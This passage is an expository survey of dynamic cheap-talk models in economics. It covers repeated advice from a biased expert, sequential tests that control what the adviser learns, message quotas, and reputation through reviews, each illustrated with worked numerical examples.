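An earlier draft, *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013), illustrates this with a piano teacher who wants parents to spend more on lessons than their child's talent justifies. The bias is 0.256, too large for a single report to convey anything. The teacher first tells the parents of the least talented 6 percent and the most talented 2 percent that their child is "interesting". These parents initially spend 0.253, the average talent of the two groups combined, and learn which group their child is in before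 making the second decision. The parents' loss over both periods is 0.144, compared with 0.167 under babbling.

This is the non-monotonic two-round equilibrium, with a stopping probability of 1/2 because the two decisions count equally. At a bias of 3/10, the version with cutoffs of 0.02 and 0.99 would be an equilibrium if the first decision counted for 65 percent of the total.

### Why ever finer intervals never reach the truth

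The sender can use several periods to narrow down the state step by step, which can help a little. With a bias of 1/12 and two equally important decisions, the best single report splits the states at 1/3, and the receiver's total loss is 0.0556. Golosov and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the sender first says whether the state is above 0.248 and, if it is, says before the second decision whether it is above 0.457. This lowers the total loss to 0.0520.

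But the narrowing soon has to stop. After the sender splits an interval for the last time, the receiver learns nothing more, so it repeats the same action until the end. A sender at the cutoff therefore compares the same two actions in every remaining period, as in a single report, and is indifferent only if the upper piece is 4b longer than the lower one. The sender therefore cannot split an interval of length 4b or less in this way.

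When the bias b is 1/10, a receiver who knows that the state lies in an interval of length 4b = 0.4 will never learn more. When b is 3/10, 4b is greater than 1, so even the first split is impossible. Threats and rewards do not change this, because after the last split the sender has no information left to reward the receiver for taking an action that lowers the receiver's own payoff.

### Groups of distant states

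A small exaggeration brings the action closer to what the sender wants, but a large one overshoots. When the state is θ, the sender wants the action θ + b, so it prefers the action θ to any action above θ + 2b, and it never wants to understate the state. If the receiver already knows that the state is one of a few values at least 2b apart, the sender will say which one it is. Golosov and colleagues call such a set a separable group, and they credit Krishna and Morgan with the idea of pooling distant types first and separating them later.

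The hard part is to make the sender name the right group. It is easy if the sender is myopic, meaning that it cares only about the current period. The simplest example has two periods, a uniform prior and a bias below 1/16:

1. For every number ε from 0 to 1/8, the four states 1/8 − ε, 3/8 + ε, 1/2 + ε and 1 − ε share a message. With ε = 0.05, for instance, the group is 0.075, 0.425, 0.55 and 0.95.
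2. Each state x between 1/8 and 3/8 shares a message with its mirror image, 1 − x.
3. Every group averages 1/2, so the receiver chooses 1/2 in the first period whatever it hears.
4. In the second period the sender names the state, and the receiver acts on it.

A myopic sender has no reason to name the wrong group, since every message leads to the same first action. It is honest in the second period because the closest members of any group are 1/8 apart, which is more than 2b.

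The limit of 1/16 comes from this grouping. At a bias of 1/10, the members of a group must be at least 0.2 apart, and a different grouping achieves this. It joins each state 0.5 + t in the middle fifth of the scale with the states 0.1 − t/√2 and 0.9 − t/√2, and pairs every other state with its mirror image. The receiver gives the middle state of each trio a probability of 41 percent and the other two 29 percent each, so the average is again 1/2.

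At a bias of 3/10, no arrangement works with two periods. A single report conveys nothing at that bias, so every first message must lead to 1/2. A state of 0.45 would then have to be paired with a state above 1/2 that is at least 0.6 away, and no such state exists.

Even when it works, the scheme can leave the receiver worse off than a single report would. At a bias of 1/10, the receiver loses 1/12 in the first period and nothing afterwards, whereas acting on the best single report would lose it 0.0308 every period. If the decisions are equally important, the receiver does better with the single report when there are two decisions and with full revelation when there are three or more.

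### Rewarding a patient sender

A sender who cares about later periods will not name the right group under this scheme. Suppose the bias is 1/20 and the state is 0.375. The sender should name the group 0.125, 0.375, 0.5 and 1. If it instead names the group that contains 0.425 and then claims that state, the first action is still 1/2, but the second is 0.425, the action the sender wants.

To prevent this, the first actions have to differ between groups. If choosing another group would get the sender a better action later, it must also get the sender a worse action now. Golosov and colleagues find first actions that do this for every state at once. They divide the scale into four intervals and pair each state in one interval with a state in another. The sender first recommends actions that suit neither party very well and names the state only later.

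For a bias of 1/100, their formulas give a plan with 45 equally important decisions. The states 0 and 0.978 are partners in it:

1. In either state, the sender recommends an action of about 0.895 for nine periods and about 0.978 for one.
2. If the receiver has followed every recommendation, the sender then names the state, and the receiver acts on it for the remaining 35 periods.
3. If the receiver has ever refused, the sender conveys nothing more.

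A sender at 0 wants an action of 0.01, so the first ten periods are very bad for it. It has no better option, because every other group starts with recommendations at least as high, and the receiver treats any unexpected opening message as coming from this pair.

If this sender pretends that the state is 0.01, all 35 later actions will be ideal for it, which reduces its loss by 35 × 0.01² = 0.0035. But 0.01 has a different partner state, and the recommendations for that pair are slightly higher, so the action in the tenth period rises from 0.978 to about 0.982. Because that action is already far from the sender's ideal, this small change adds about 0.007 to its loss, twice the reduction from the later actions.

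### Why the receiver follows bad advice

The receiver can tell that the first recommendation is far from optimal. Suppose it has narrowed the state down to 0 or 0.978 and considers them equally likely. Its best guess is 0.489, with an expected squared error of 0.24 per period. If it follows the recommendations, it loses about 0.40 in each of the first nine periods and 0.48 in the tenth, or about 4.1 in total. It then learns the truth and loses nothing more. If it refuses, it must rely on its guess for all 45 periods and loses about 10.8. So it obeys, provided it believes that the sender will otherwise reveal nothing more.

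Learning which of the two states is true is worth much less when they are close together. For the partners 0.958 and 0.978, that knowledge would not justify nine periods at 0.895. The construction therefore gives such a pair the same first recommendation as a more distant pair. The receiver follows this recommendation because it may be facing the distant pair, and it learns which pair it is facing before the final disclosure.

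The construction also depends on the receiver's prior beliefs, and it does not work with the uniform prior of the running examples. In the example here, the receiver obeys only if it gives the state 0 a probability below about 81 percent. A uniform prior would make that probability 99 percent, because the low states are spread over a much longer interval than their high partners. The receiver would then choose an action near 0.

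The main theorem assumes quadratic losses and two parties who weight every period equally. It states that for each bias up to 1/61, full revelation is possible for an open set of priors, so a suitable prior remains suitable after small enough changes, provided there are at least T* periods. It gives no general value for T*. The limit is 1/61 because the receiver would reject the early advice at larger biases. The sender would be willing to follow the scheme at any bias below 1/16. Both running examples fall outside these limits, and the theorem leaves open whether some other scheme could get a patient sender to reveal everything at a bias of 1/10.

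### The cost of learning everything

Even a long series of decisions does not make the loss from the short early phase negligible if the parties are equally patient. The longer the receiver will act on the truth, the more the sender gains from a small exaggeration, so the early actions have to hurt more. Golosov and colleagues lengthen the game either by stretching every phase in proportion, which leaves the average loss unchanged, or by adding babbling at the start.

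Earlier results give a lower limit on this loss. When both parties are equally patient, a series of actions is equivalent to a lottery, so the receiver's average loss over all periods is at least as high as under the best binding rule for a single decision. With a uniform prior, that rule lets the sender pick any action up to 1 − b, and the receiver's loss is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087 at a bias of 1/10 and 0.054 at 3/10. This limit holds for any number of periods, even if the receiver knows the state in most of them.

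If the receiver always chose the best action given its current beliefs, the higher limits for mediated talk, 0.03 and 0.07, would apply instead. Talk spread over several decisions can do better than any talk before a single decision only because the receiver sometimes knowingly takes a bad action in return for later information.

The same receiver has to make all the decisions. If a different person made each decision and cared only about that one, nobody would accept a loss to inform a successor. Golosov and colleagues say this distinguishes their model from those in which one sender addresses several receivers.

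Unlike with a single report, equilibria with more intervals are not always better for the two parties. With two decisions at a bias of 0.08, the best single report has three intervals and a total loss of 0.0527. Golosov and colleagues describe another equilibrium that ends with four intervals but has a higher total loss, 0.0531. The sender keeps two of the intervals together until after the first decision, and the finer split comes too late to make up for this.

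A receiver who is more patient than the sender does much better. The early actions need to offset only what the impatient sender expects to gain later, while the receiver benefits from the truth for a long time. Golosov and colleagues show that full revelation is possible for any bias below 1/16 and almost any prior, including the uniform one, if the receiver is patient enough and the horizon long enough. They prove this for a version in which the parties can change actions at any moment. As the receiver becomes perfectly patient and the horizon grows, its average loss falls to zero. They suggest this may be one reason to hire consultants for short periods rather than permanent advisers.

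### Would the sender really stay silent?

After a refusal, the sender is supposed to withhold the truth for the rest of the game. This is an equilibrium, as is the silence after a lottery, but in both cases the parties would have good reason to abandon it.

Suppose the receiver has refused, and the two possible states are still 0 and 0.978 with equal odds. The receiver will choose 0.489 from now on. A sender at 0 wants 0.01, so it prefers the action 0 to 0.489. A sender at 0.978 wants 0.988, so it prefers 0.978 to 0.489. The receiver and both types of sender would therefore gain if the sender named the state at once. They could also trust this new plan, because honesty is in the sender's interest and nothing remains to be renegotiated afterwards. Because the two states are so far apart, the final disclosure is credible, but the threat to withhold it is hard to believe.

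If the receiver expects the sender to relent, it will ignore early advice that is against its interest, and a patient sender will again name the wrong group. Partner states that are close together are an exception. If the states are 0.958 and 0.978 and equally likely, silence leads the receiver to choose 0.968, exactly the action the lower type wants.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, make the general objection that two parties who can talk freely would rather return to cooperation than carry out a punishment that hurts both. They note that earlier researchers on dynamic cheap talk, including Golosov and colleagues, did not consider renegotiation. Kivinen and Kuzmics's results are for relationships with a new state each period, so they do not show what survives renegotiation when the state stays the same.

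An informed sender is hard to renegotiate with when some type prefers the existing plan, as is usually the case. Frug and Gavan (2026) find in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon* that every equilibrium of a single-report game with a fully informed sender passes their test for this reason. This defence against renegotiation fails for the pair 0 and 0.978, because only two types remain and both want to speak.

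Commitment would remove the problem of threats that the receiver would later want to withdraw, but the setting would then no longer be pure cheap talk. *Keeping Experts Honest* (Fonseca, 2023) studies a decision-maker who cannot pay a biased expert but can commit to future decision rules. The expert receives noisy binary signals. In the 2026 version, the best rule is a randomised grim trigger, a punishment that never ends once it starts.

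### Coordination on an intricate plan

Even with a credible threat, both parties must know which states are partners, which actions the expert should recommend for each pair and when each pair should separate. Golosov and colleagues concede that their equilibria are complex and do not claim that anyone communicates this way. They see the construction as a scheme a decision-maker could design and a biased expert would willingly follow. They also suggest that the parties could use it for a slowly changing state if the expert checked it only occasionally and they started again after each check.

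A small error in the receiver's estimate of the bias would do little damage. If the sender's bias is 0.002 larger than the receiver thinks, the sender behaves exactly as if the state were 0.002 higher, so the receiver's final action is usually off by only 0.002.

Indifference is a more serious weakness. In the example with a bias of 1/100, a sender whose state is above 0.958 expects the same total loss from giving the recommendations meant for its own state as from giving those meant for any other state above 0.958, so it neither gains nor loses by being honest. This indifference undermined the mediation rule in the experiment of Casella and colleagues, and a scheme that relies on indifferent senders to pick the right recommendation from a continuum may be at least as fragile.

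## An adviser who learns the facts in stages

In every model so far, the sender knows the state before the conversation begins. But a doctor has to examine a patient before giving advice, and an appraiser has to inspect the house. If the receiver can control what such an adviser learns and when, a conversation can convey far more. In the uniform-quadratic model with a bias of 1/10, a series of simple tests can reduce the receiver's loss from 0.0308 down to almost 0.0013.

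### Why a sender who knows less is more honest

Suppose the bias is 1/10 and the sender knows only whether the state is below or above 1/2. If it is below, the state averages 0.25 and the sender wants the action 0.35. An honest report leads to 0.25, which is closer to 0.35 than the 0.75 that a lie would produce, so the sender is honest.

A fully informed sender would not always report this split truthfully, because at a state of 0.45 it would want an action of 0.55 and would say "above". The less informed sender may also face a state of 0.45, but it doesn't know this, and lying would move the action further from its ideal in four fifths of the states it considers possible.

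Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, credits Fischer and Stocken (2001) with showing that a receiver can gain by limiting what the sender knows. A sender who learns only which of several intervals contains the state will report that interval honestly as long as any two neighbouring intervals have a combined length of at least 4b. When the bias b is 1/10, five intervals of length 0.2 meet this condition, and the receiver's loss is 0.0033.

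If a fully informed sender made the decision, the receiver's loss would be b², or 0.01. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, found that communication can be better than such delegation when the sender's information is restricted, which reverses an earlier result.

### Tests with falling cutoffs

Ivanov's 2015 model replaces the single test with a series. In each period the receiver chooses a test, and the sender runs it, privately sees the result, and then sends a message. The receiver acts after the last message. Each test shows only whether the state is above a cutoff, and the receiver can fix all the cutoffs in advance.

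If the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does, the cutoffs have to fall from one test to the next. In Ivanov's example, the military wants Congress to spend more on a weapon than Congress would like. The weapon is worth more the higher the temperature at which it still works. Congress should have the military test it first at the highest temperature and then at lower and lower ones, reporting after each test.

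At a bias of 1/10, the receiver could use seven tests, with cutoffs at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The first report of "above" fixes the action at the midpoint of the states still possible. If every report is "below", the receiver chooses 0.1. The table shows what a sender expects to lose if it has been honest so far and the current result is "below".

| Cutoff | Action after "above" | Sender's expected loss from honesty | Sender's expected loss from saying "above" |
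|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.0119 | 0.2275 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.0121 | 0.1758 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.0123 | 0.1308 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.0125 | 0.0925 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0128 | 0.0608 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.0133 | 0.0358 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 |

At the third test, for example, a sender who sees "below 0.7" knows only that the state is between 0 and 0.7. If the sender says "above", the action will be 0.75, which is probably much too high. The sender would also give up the later tests, whose results would bring the action close to the state.

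A sender who sees "above 0.7" at this test knows that the state is between 0.7 and 0.8 and wants the action 0.85. It could have got that action by saying "above" at the previous test, but it did not yet know enough to prefer it. The highest action still available is 0.75, and the sender gets it by telling the truth.

Rising cutoffs would fail because the sender could gain by lying. Suppose the tests went up in steps of 0.1 and the sender had just learned that the state was between 0.4 and 0.5. It would want 0.55 on average, and could get exactly that by saying "above 0.5" now and "below 0.6" after the next test.

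The same eight intervals would also fail if the sender learned its interval in one step. A sender who knew at the outset that the state was between 0.6 and 0.7 would want 0.75, so it would name the next interval up.

### How much the receiver can learn

The receiver's loss with these seven tests is 0.0018. More tests between 1 and 0.4 would lower it further, because the steps there can be as small as the receiver likes. Below 0.4, the need to keep the sender honest limits how small the steps can be. Wherever the last test splits the range from 0 to x, the two possible actions are x/2 apart. A sender who learns that the state is below the cutoff wants an action b above the lower one, so it reports honestly only if x/2 is at least 2b. The last test must therefore split a range of length at least 4b, and an even split is best.

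With very many tests, the receiver learns any state above 4b almost exactly and learns which half of the remaining range contains a lower state. Its loss approaches

2 × (2b)³/12 = 4b³/3.

At a bias of 1/10 this is 0.0013, and 13 tests are enough to come within 10 percent of it.

Ivanov also covers non-uniform priors. The method works if 1 minus the average state is more than 2b, which for the uniform prior means a bias below 1/4. The receiver can then learn the state as precisely as it likes above a threshold x. This threshold is the largest value that exceeds the average of the states below it by exactly 2b, and it rises if high states are more likely. With a bias of 1/10, it is 0.4 for the uniform prior and 0.6 for a prior with density 2θ.

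The table gives the receiver's loss with the uniform prior. The first two loss columns are for a fully informed sender, and the other two are for a sender who knows only the test results.

| Bias | Best single report | Best mediator | One test, several intervals | Many tests, falling cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 | 0.0000013 |
| 1/20 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
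| 1/10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 |
| 3/10 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, the loss with one test is about b²/3, so the loss with many tests is smaller by a factor of about 1/(4b). This factor is 2.5 at a bias of 1/10 and 25 at 1/100, and it grows without bound as the bias goes to zero. The absolute difference between the two losses shrinks to zero, because both losses do.

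At a bias of 3/10, these tests are useless because a single test leads to actions 0.5 apart, whatever the cutoff, and the sender reports honestly only if the gap is at least 0.6. A receiver with access to a good mediator would do better to let the sender learn everything.

### Why the mediation bound does not apply

A loss of 0.0013 is far below 0.03, the lower limit on the loss under mediated talk when the bias is 1/10. That limit assumes the sender knows the state, so honesty must be in the sender's interest in every state.

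A sender who learns in stages cannot base its reports on the exact state. If the state is 0.39, the seven tests lead to the action 0.3. A sender who knew the state would want 0.49 and would say "above 0.4", but a sender who has learned only that the state is below 0.4 has no reason to lie. Honesty needs to be worthwhile only on average over the states the sender considers possible, which removes most of the conditions behind the bound.

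The sender's expected loss still equals the receiver's plus b². So before any test, the sender, like the receiver, prefers this arrangement to a mediator, even though the sender will know less when it reports.

### A second test that depends on the first answer

The receiver can do better still if it can choose each test in light of earlier reports. Ivanov notes that two periods are then enough for full revelation. At a bias of 1/10, one such plan works as follows:

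1. The first test tells the sender that the state is one of two values 1/2 apart, such as 0.3 and 0.8.
2. The sender names the pair.
3. The receiver orders a test that distinguishes the two members of the named pair and shows nothing about any other state.
4. The sender reports the result, and the receiver acts on it.

If the sender is honest, the action is always 0.1 below its ideal, for a loss of 0.01. If it names the wrong pair, it will never find out which of the two states in the correct pair is true. The best action it can then hope for is 0.65, halfway between its ideal actions of 0.4 and 0.9, for a loss of 0.0625. In the last step, the sender is honest because a false report would move the action by 0.5, far more than the 0.1 it wants.

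This plan works for biases up to 1/4. Above that, the state 1/2 has no possible partner, because no other state is more than 2b away from it.

In *Dynamic cheap talk with static informational control*, Frug (2016) calls the assumptions behind Ivanov's constructions "very demanding" because the receiver has to alter the sender's information during the conversation. Frug shows that full revelation is possible if the bias is small enough, even when the receiver controls only the first test and the sender then learns the state regardless of what it reported.

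Mirror-image pairs help to explain how this is possible. Suppose the bias is 1/20 and the sender knows that the state is 0.3 or 0.7, with equal odds. If it claims that the state is 0.35 or 0.65, it will later get its ideal action if the state is 0.3, but at most 0.65 when it wants 0.75 if the state is 0.7. The false claim doubles its expected loss from 0.0025 to 0.005. A sender who already knew that the state was 0.3 would make the false claim, which is why the several-decision scheme for a fully informed, patient sender needed early actions that carried a loss. Near the middle of the scale, mirror images are too close together, so a complete plan would need to group states differently there.

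### When the sender learns ahead

All these plans fail if the sender can get information before the receiver wants it to. If the sender could run all seven tests before giving its first answer, it would already know its interval and would exaggerate. If it could learn the exact state, the receiver's loss could not fall below the mediation bound.

Even a little private knowledge can change the sender's incentives in the plan with falling cutoffs. Suppose the sender in the seven-test example secretly knows that the state is above 0.6 and then sees "below 0.7". The sender now knows the state is between 0.6 and 0.7, wants 0.75, and gets exactly that by falsely saying "above". This contradicts Ivanov's claim that a sender who privately knows whether the state is above or below some level would have the same incentives in this plan.

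The damage is more widespread in the plan with pairs. A sender who knows in advance whether the state is above 1/2 can work out the exact state from the first test. If the state is 0.3, the sender can name the pair 0.4 and 0.9, ignore the second test and claim 0.4, which is the sender's ideal action. The sender can do the same in almost every other state.

By contrast, the plan with falling cutoffs works without a promise to stop talking. Ivanov shows that the receiver need not commit to its series of tests, because the sender can respond to an unexpected test by revealing nothing more. In the seven-test example, the receiver also has little reason to keep talking after a report of "above 0.7", because the remaining states are less than 0.2 apart and the sender would always claim the highest one. More tests after a report of "below" would only make that report more attractive to a sender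 who had seen "below".

The model also assumes that tests are free. If each test has a fixed cost, the receiver may prefer one test with several cutoffs to a long series of tests.

### Learning that the receiver does not control

A client usually cannot choose the order in which an adviser learns the facts. Frug (2019), in *On Strategic Transmission of Gradually Arriving Information*, studies an adviser whose information arrives on a schedule that neither party chooses. Each finding narrows the range of states the adviser considers possible, and the adviser reports after each one.

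Suppose each finding halves the range that could contain the state. At a bias of 1/10, the sender reports the first two findings honestly, and the receiver learns which quarter of the scale contains the state. The receiver's loss is 0.0052, about a sixth of the loss from a fully informed sender's best report. Further reports convey nothing, because the remaining range is shorter than 4b. At a bias of 1/100, the sender is honest for five rounds, dividing the scale into 32 equal intervals. A fully informed sender could divide it into only seven, the longest covering more than a quarter of the scale.

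Frug proves that the receiver can always narrow the state down to a range shorter than 4b if the lower part of each split contains at least about 38 percent of the range. The receiver's loss is then at most 4b²/3. The exact minimum share is the inverse square of the golden ratio, and the equilibrium can fail below it.

If the lower part is too small, the sender can gain by lying. Suppose the bias is 1/6, the first finding splits the scale at 1/3, and the next splits the upper part at 5/9. A sender who learns that the state is below 1/3 wants the action 1/3 on average. An honest report leads to the action 1/6, while saying "above 1/3" and then "below 5/9" leads to 4/9, which is closer to 1/3.

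The mirror image of this schedule, which splits at 2/3 and then at 4/9, does not have this problem. A sender who learns that the state is between 4/9 and 2/3 would like to claim that it is above 2/3, but has already said that it is below 2/3. As with Ivanov's tests, early findings should rule out high states before the sender knows enough to want to exaggerate.

### A sender who chooses its own tests

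The receiver may not even see which tests the sender runs. *Strategic Gradual Learning and Information Transmission* (Frug, 2015) gives the example of a patient who is equally likely to be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill. In these three cases, the patient wants to spend 0, 1 or 2 on treatment, while the doctor wants them to spend 0, 2 or 3. A doctor who knew the diagnosis from the start would call a mild illness severe, so the patient could learn only whether they were ill.

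Now suppose the doctor has two day-long examinations, one that detects only the severe illness and one that detects only the mild one. The patient will believe a report of severe illness only if it comes at the end of the first day. If the doctor looks for the severe illness first and does not find it, the patient may still be healthy. Claiming a severe illness would then give the doctor an average loss of 2, compared with 0.5 for waiting another day and reporting honestly.

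Looking for the mild illness first would let the doctor exaggerate a mild case. But if that examination found nothing, the doctor would have to decide whether to report a severe illness without knowing whether the patient was healthy. The doctor's average loss under this plan is 4/3, compared with 2/3 under the honest plan. The doctor therefore looks for the severe illness first and reports honestly, even though the patient cannot observe the examinations.

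The result extends to longer scales when each test can check only one state. With equally likely states numbered 1 to 50 and a bias of 2, the receiver can learn every state from 20 upward exactly, but a fully informed sender's best report lumps states 29 to 50 together.

However, the whole advantage disappears if the sender tests in secret and can choose any cutoff. Frug proves that, for finite scales, every equilibrium then conveys the same information as some single report by a fully informed sender. If the bias is 1/10 and the receiver asks the sender to test whether the state is above 1/2, the sender will secretly test at 0.4 instead. It does so because it prefers the action 0.75 to 0.25 whenever the state is above 0.4. The receiver would anticipate this and lower its response to "above", which would lead the sender to lower the cutoff again. The process ends at 0.3, the cutoff in the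 best single report.

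## Many questions over time, each about a new fact

An investment adviser may assess a different fund every month, and a referee may report on one project after another. The same sender and receiver then meet repeatedly, but each decision depends on a new state. Although the receiver doesn't question the sender at greater length about any one state, the prospect of further questions can make each report more informative, which improves the receiver's decisions on average.

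The receiver can achieve this in two ways. It can count how often the sender uses each message and require the counts to match the known odds of the states. Or, if it later learns whether each report was true, it can base its future trust on the sender's honesty.

### A quota of favourable reports

*Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) shows how counting works in an example with two equally likely states. Suppose each project is either good or bad, and an expert advises the receiver whether to accept it. The 1.5 in the table could be any number between 1 and 2.

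| Project | Expert's payoff if rejected | Receiver's payoff if rejected | Expert's payoff if accepted | Receiver's payoff if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The expert wants every project accepted, so a single report conveys nothing. The receiver accepts anyway, because accepting gives it 1 on average and rejecting gives it 0.5. The expert then gets 2.

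Now suppose there are 100 projects, and the receiver allows 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable reports. It follows each report until one kind runs out, then rejects all the remaining projects if the favourable reports ran out, or accepts them if the unfavourable ones did. It therefore accepts exactly 50 projects whatever the expert says. Praising a bad project gains the expert 0.5, but it uses up a favourable report that would gain the expert 1 on a good project. An expert who cares equally about all 100 decisions does best to be honest.

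The number of good projects will rarely be exactly 50. If the adviser reports honestly, the quota for one kind of report runs out about 8 projects before the end on average, and the receiver gets about half of the remaining decisions wrong. The receiver's average payoff is about 1.44, compared with 1 if it had no information and 1.5 if it always knew the state. With 10,000 projects, less than 1 percent of decisions come after a quota has run out.

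The expert's average payoff is about 1.75, so it would prefer no communication, which gives it 2. But it cannot get 2 by reporting at random, because the receiver would still reject half of the projects and the expert's average would fall to about 1.63.

The receiver also needs a reason to keep to the quota, since it may have to reject a project that the expert has just called good. In Renault and colleagues' model, the expert sees every decision and permanently stops giving information if the receiver breaks the quota. A patient receiver will not risk this. The threat is credible because this expert prefers babbling.

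An impatient expert is tempted to use up its praise too early, and shorter blocks of projects reduce the temptation. The shortest block covers two projects. The expert reports honestly on the first, and on the second the receiver does the opposite of what it did on the first. With the payoffs in the table, this works if the second decision counts more than two thirds as much as the first, but it raises the receiver's average payoff only to between 1.13 and 1.2.

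### What counting can achieve

Renault and colleagues prove a general result for any finite number of states and actions. If the sender and receiver are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to any outcome in which the receiver gets at least its babbling payoff and the sender cannot gain by swapping its reports between states. The result requires that at least one outcome meet both conditions strictly and that the parties have a public random device or use jointly controlled lotteries.

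The swapping condition depends on how much the expert values getting its preferred decision in each state. In the example, acceptance is worth 1 to the expert if the project is good and 0.5 if it is bad. If these values were reversed, the expert would use its limited praise on bad projects and the quota would be useless.

In the uniform-quadratic model, the sender never gains by swapping reports, whatever its bias. Suppose the receiver divides the scale into ten equal intervals and requires the sender to name each one equally often. The average action is then 1/2 however the sender assigns its reports. The sender's average loss is again the receiver's plus b², so the sender can reduce its own loss only by reducing the receiver's. Over a long series of questions, the receiver's loss approaches 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, at a bias of either 1/10 or 3/10. With the best single report, the loss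 is 0.0308 and 0.0833 respectively. Finer intervals would reduce the loss further but would require a longer series.

The states need not be independent. For many processes, including all those with only two states, Renault and colleagues prove that more elaborate statistical checks make no other payoffs possible, and that only the long-run share of each state matters. The result holds even if the sender learns all future states at the start. It does not extend to a state that never changes.

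For some processes, the order of the reports is informative too. In one example, five states form a ring, and the state always moves to one of its two neighbours. Both parties want the action to match the state, except that the sender gains if the receiver confuses state 0 with state 1. Swapping those two reports leaves the frequencies unchanged but sometimes produces a reported jump between states that are not neighbours. If the receiver permanently stops listening after such a jump, a patient sender stays honest, provided the confusion is worth less than 1.5 times as much to it as a correct action.

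### Honesty today for trust tomorrow

Counting does not require the receiver ever to learn the truth. If it does learn the truth, it can respond to individual lies. Suppose that in the uniform-quadratic model the receiver learns the state after each decision and ignores the sender forever once it has caught a lie. An honest sender loses b² on every decision. A lie can reduce this to zero once, but the sender then loses b² + 1/12 on every later decision. If each decision counts δ times as much as the one before, honesty is the better choice in every state when

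δ ≥ b² / (b² + 1/12).

At a bias of 1/10, δ must be at least about 0.11, and at 3/10, at least about 0.52. The sender then reveals every state exactly, and the receiver's loss is zero. According to Kivinen and Kuzmics, Meng proved a folk theorem for essentially this setting in 2021. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can reach almost any payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself.

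The threat of babbling works here because the sender also suffers when the receiver is badly informed. Some senders don't, such as a risk-neutral or risk-averse salesperson who wants the highest possible action whatever the state. Honest reports lead to an action of 1/2 on average, and babbling leads to 1/2 every time. Wilson and Vespa (2019), in *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, prove that no amount of patience allows the threat of babbling to keep such a sender fully honest.

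Kivinen and Kuzmics describe this threat as sufficient in a similar game, but the sender's average payoff in that game is also the same under honesty and babbling. The receiver would need a harsher punishment, such as choosing low actions for a while. Kivinen and Kuzmics also report that Margaria and Smolin proved a folk theorem in 2018 for senders whose preferences do not depend on the state, and that it allows correlated states and very poor monitoring.

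### Ratings and reviews

Many senders face a new receiver each time. An online seller, for example, may deal with each customer only once, and a one-time customer will not make a bad purchase to punish the seller. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study when a public record can make such a seller credible.

In their example, one product in three is of high quality. Each costs 2 and is worth 3 to the customer if the quality is high and 1 if it is low. The seller gains 1 from every sale, so customers have no reason to believe its recommendations alone, and nobody buys. But customers leave reviews, which are correct with probability p. Suppose that after a bad review, future customers ignore the seller long enough to cost it 1/p. A seller who recommends a bad product gains 1 and expects to lose p × 1/p = 1, so it gains nothing on average by lying.

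If reviews are always correct, an honest seller sells a third of its products and is never punished. If they are correct only 90 percent of the time, some good products get bad reviews, and the punishments that follow reduce its average gain from 0.33 to about 0.30. If they are correct 60 percent of the time, the average gain falls to 0.11.

A seller who could commit to a reporting policy would do better by recommending every good product and half of the bad ones. Customers would still be willing to buy, so the seller would sell two thirds of its products. A public record cannot achieve this, even with perfect reviews. To keep the seller from recommending every bad product, the punishment has to cancel the gain from each lie, so the occasional lies earn it nothing. Best and Quigley prove that a patient seller can do as well as one who can commit only if reviews are perfect and the best policy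 under commitment never randomises.

They also find that showing customers less can help. In their scheme, a website displays only a good or a bad rating. It tests the seller's reports statistically after a long period, and customers do not know when the next test is due. The seller can then lie at the planned rate and still almost always pass. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, shows that coarse summary statistics can support any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to a single report, without costly punishments.

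Customers do not always benefit. Perfect reviews and honest recommendations give them an average gain of 1/3. Under the seller's favourite policy, half of the recommended products are bad and the customers' average gain is zero.

Best and Quigley compare their scheme with a 2002 rule that required US brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total, and prices began to react more strongly to them.

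### Advice without feedback

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study repeated advice when neither party can check on the other. For example, a doctor may never learn whether a patient took the prescribed medicine, and the patient may never learn whether the prescription was right. They show that the expert can attain the same payoffs as in a single exchange where it can visibly destroy some of its own payoff, up to a limit. In a long relationship, the expert loses goodwill instead, because some recommendations make the later relationship less valuable to it. This often helps, but it never gives the expert as much as it could get by committing to a reporting policy, unless a single report already does.

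*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The receiver sees only the messages and the sender never sees the actions, but the receiver can still impose quotas on messages. Jain compares this with a single exchange where the sender is partially committed and can change which states lead to which message, but not how often it uses each message overall. Patient parties can get as close as they like to every equilibrium payoff of that exchange. They can also reach averages of these payoffs by using different quotas at different times.

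In Jain's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker gets 4 from the good reform, 0 from the other and 3 from doing nothing, so the lawmaker adopts a reform only if it is at least 3/4 likely to be good. The think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from neither, whichever is good. The table gives the average payoffs under four arrangements.

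| Arrangement | Think tank | Lawmaker |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 3 |
| Best single report | 1 | 3.33 |
| Quota of one half for each reform | 1.5 | 4 |
| Quota of two thirds for reform 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

With equal quotas, the think tank can always recommend the good reform. With a quota of two thirds for reform 2, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is not. When it recommends reform 2, the chance that the reform is good is then 3/4, just enough for the lawmaker to adopt it.

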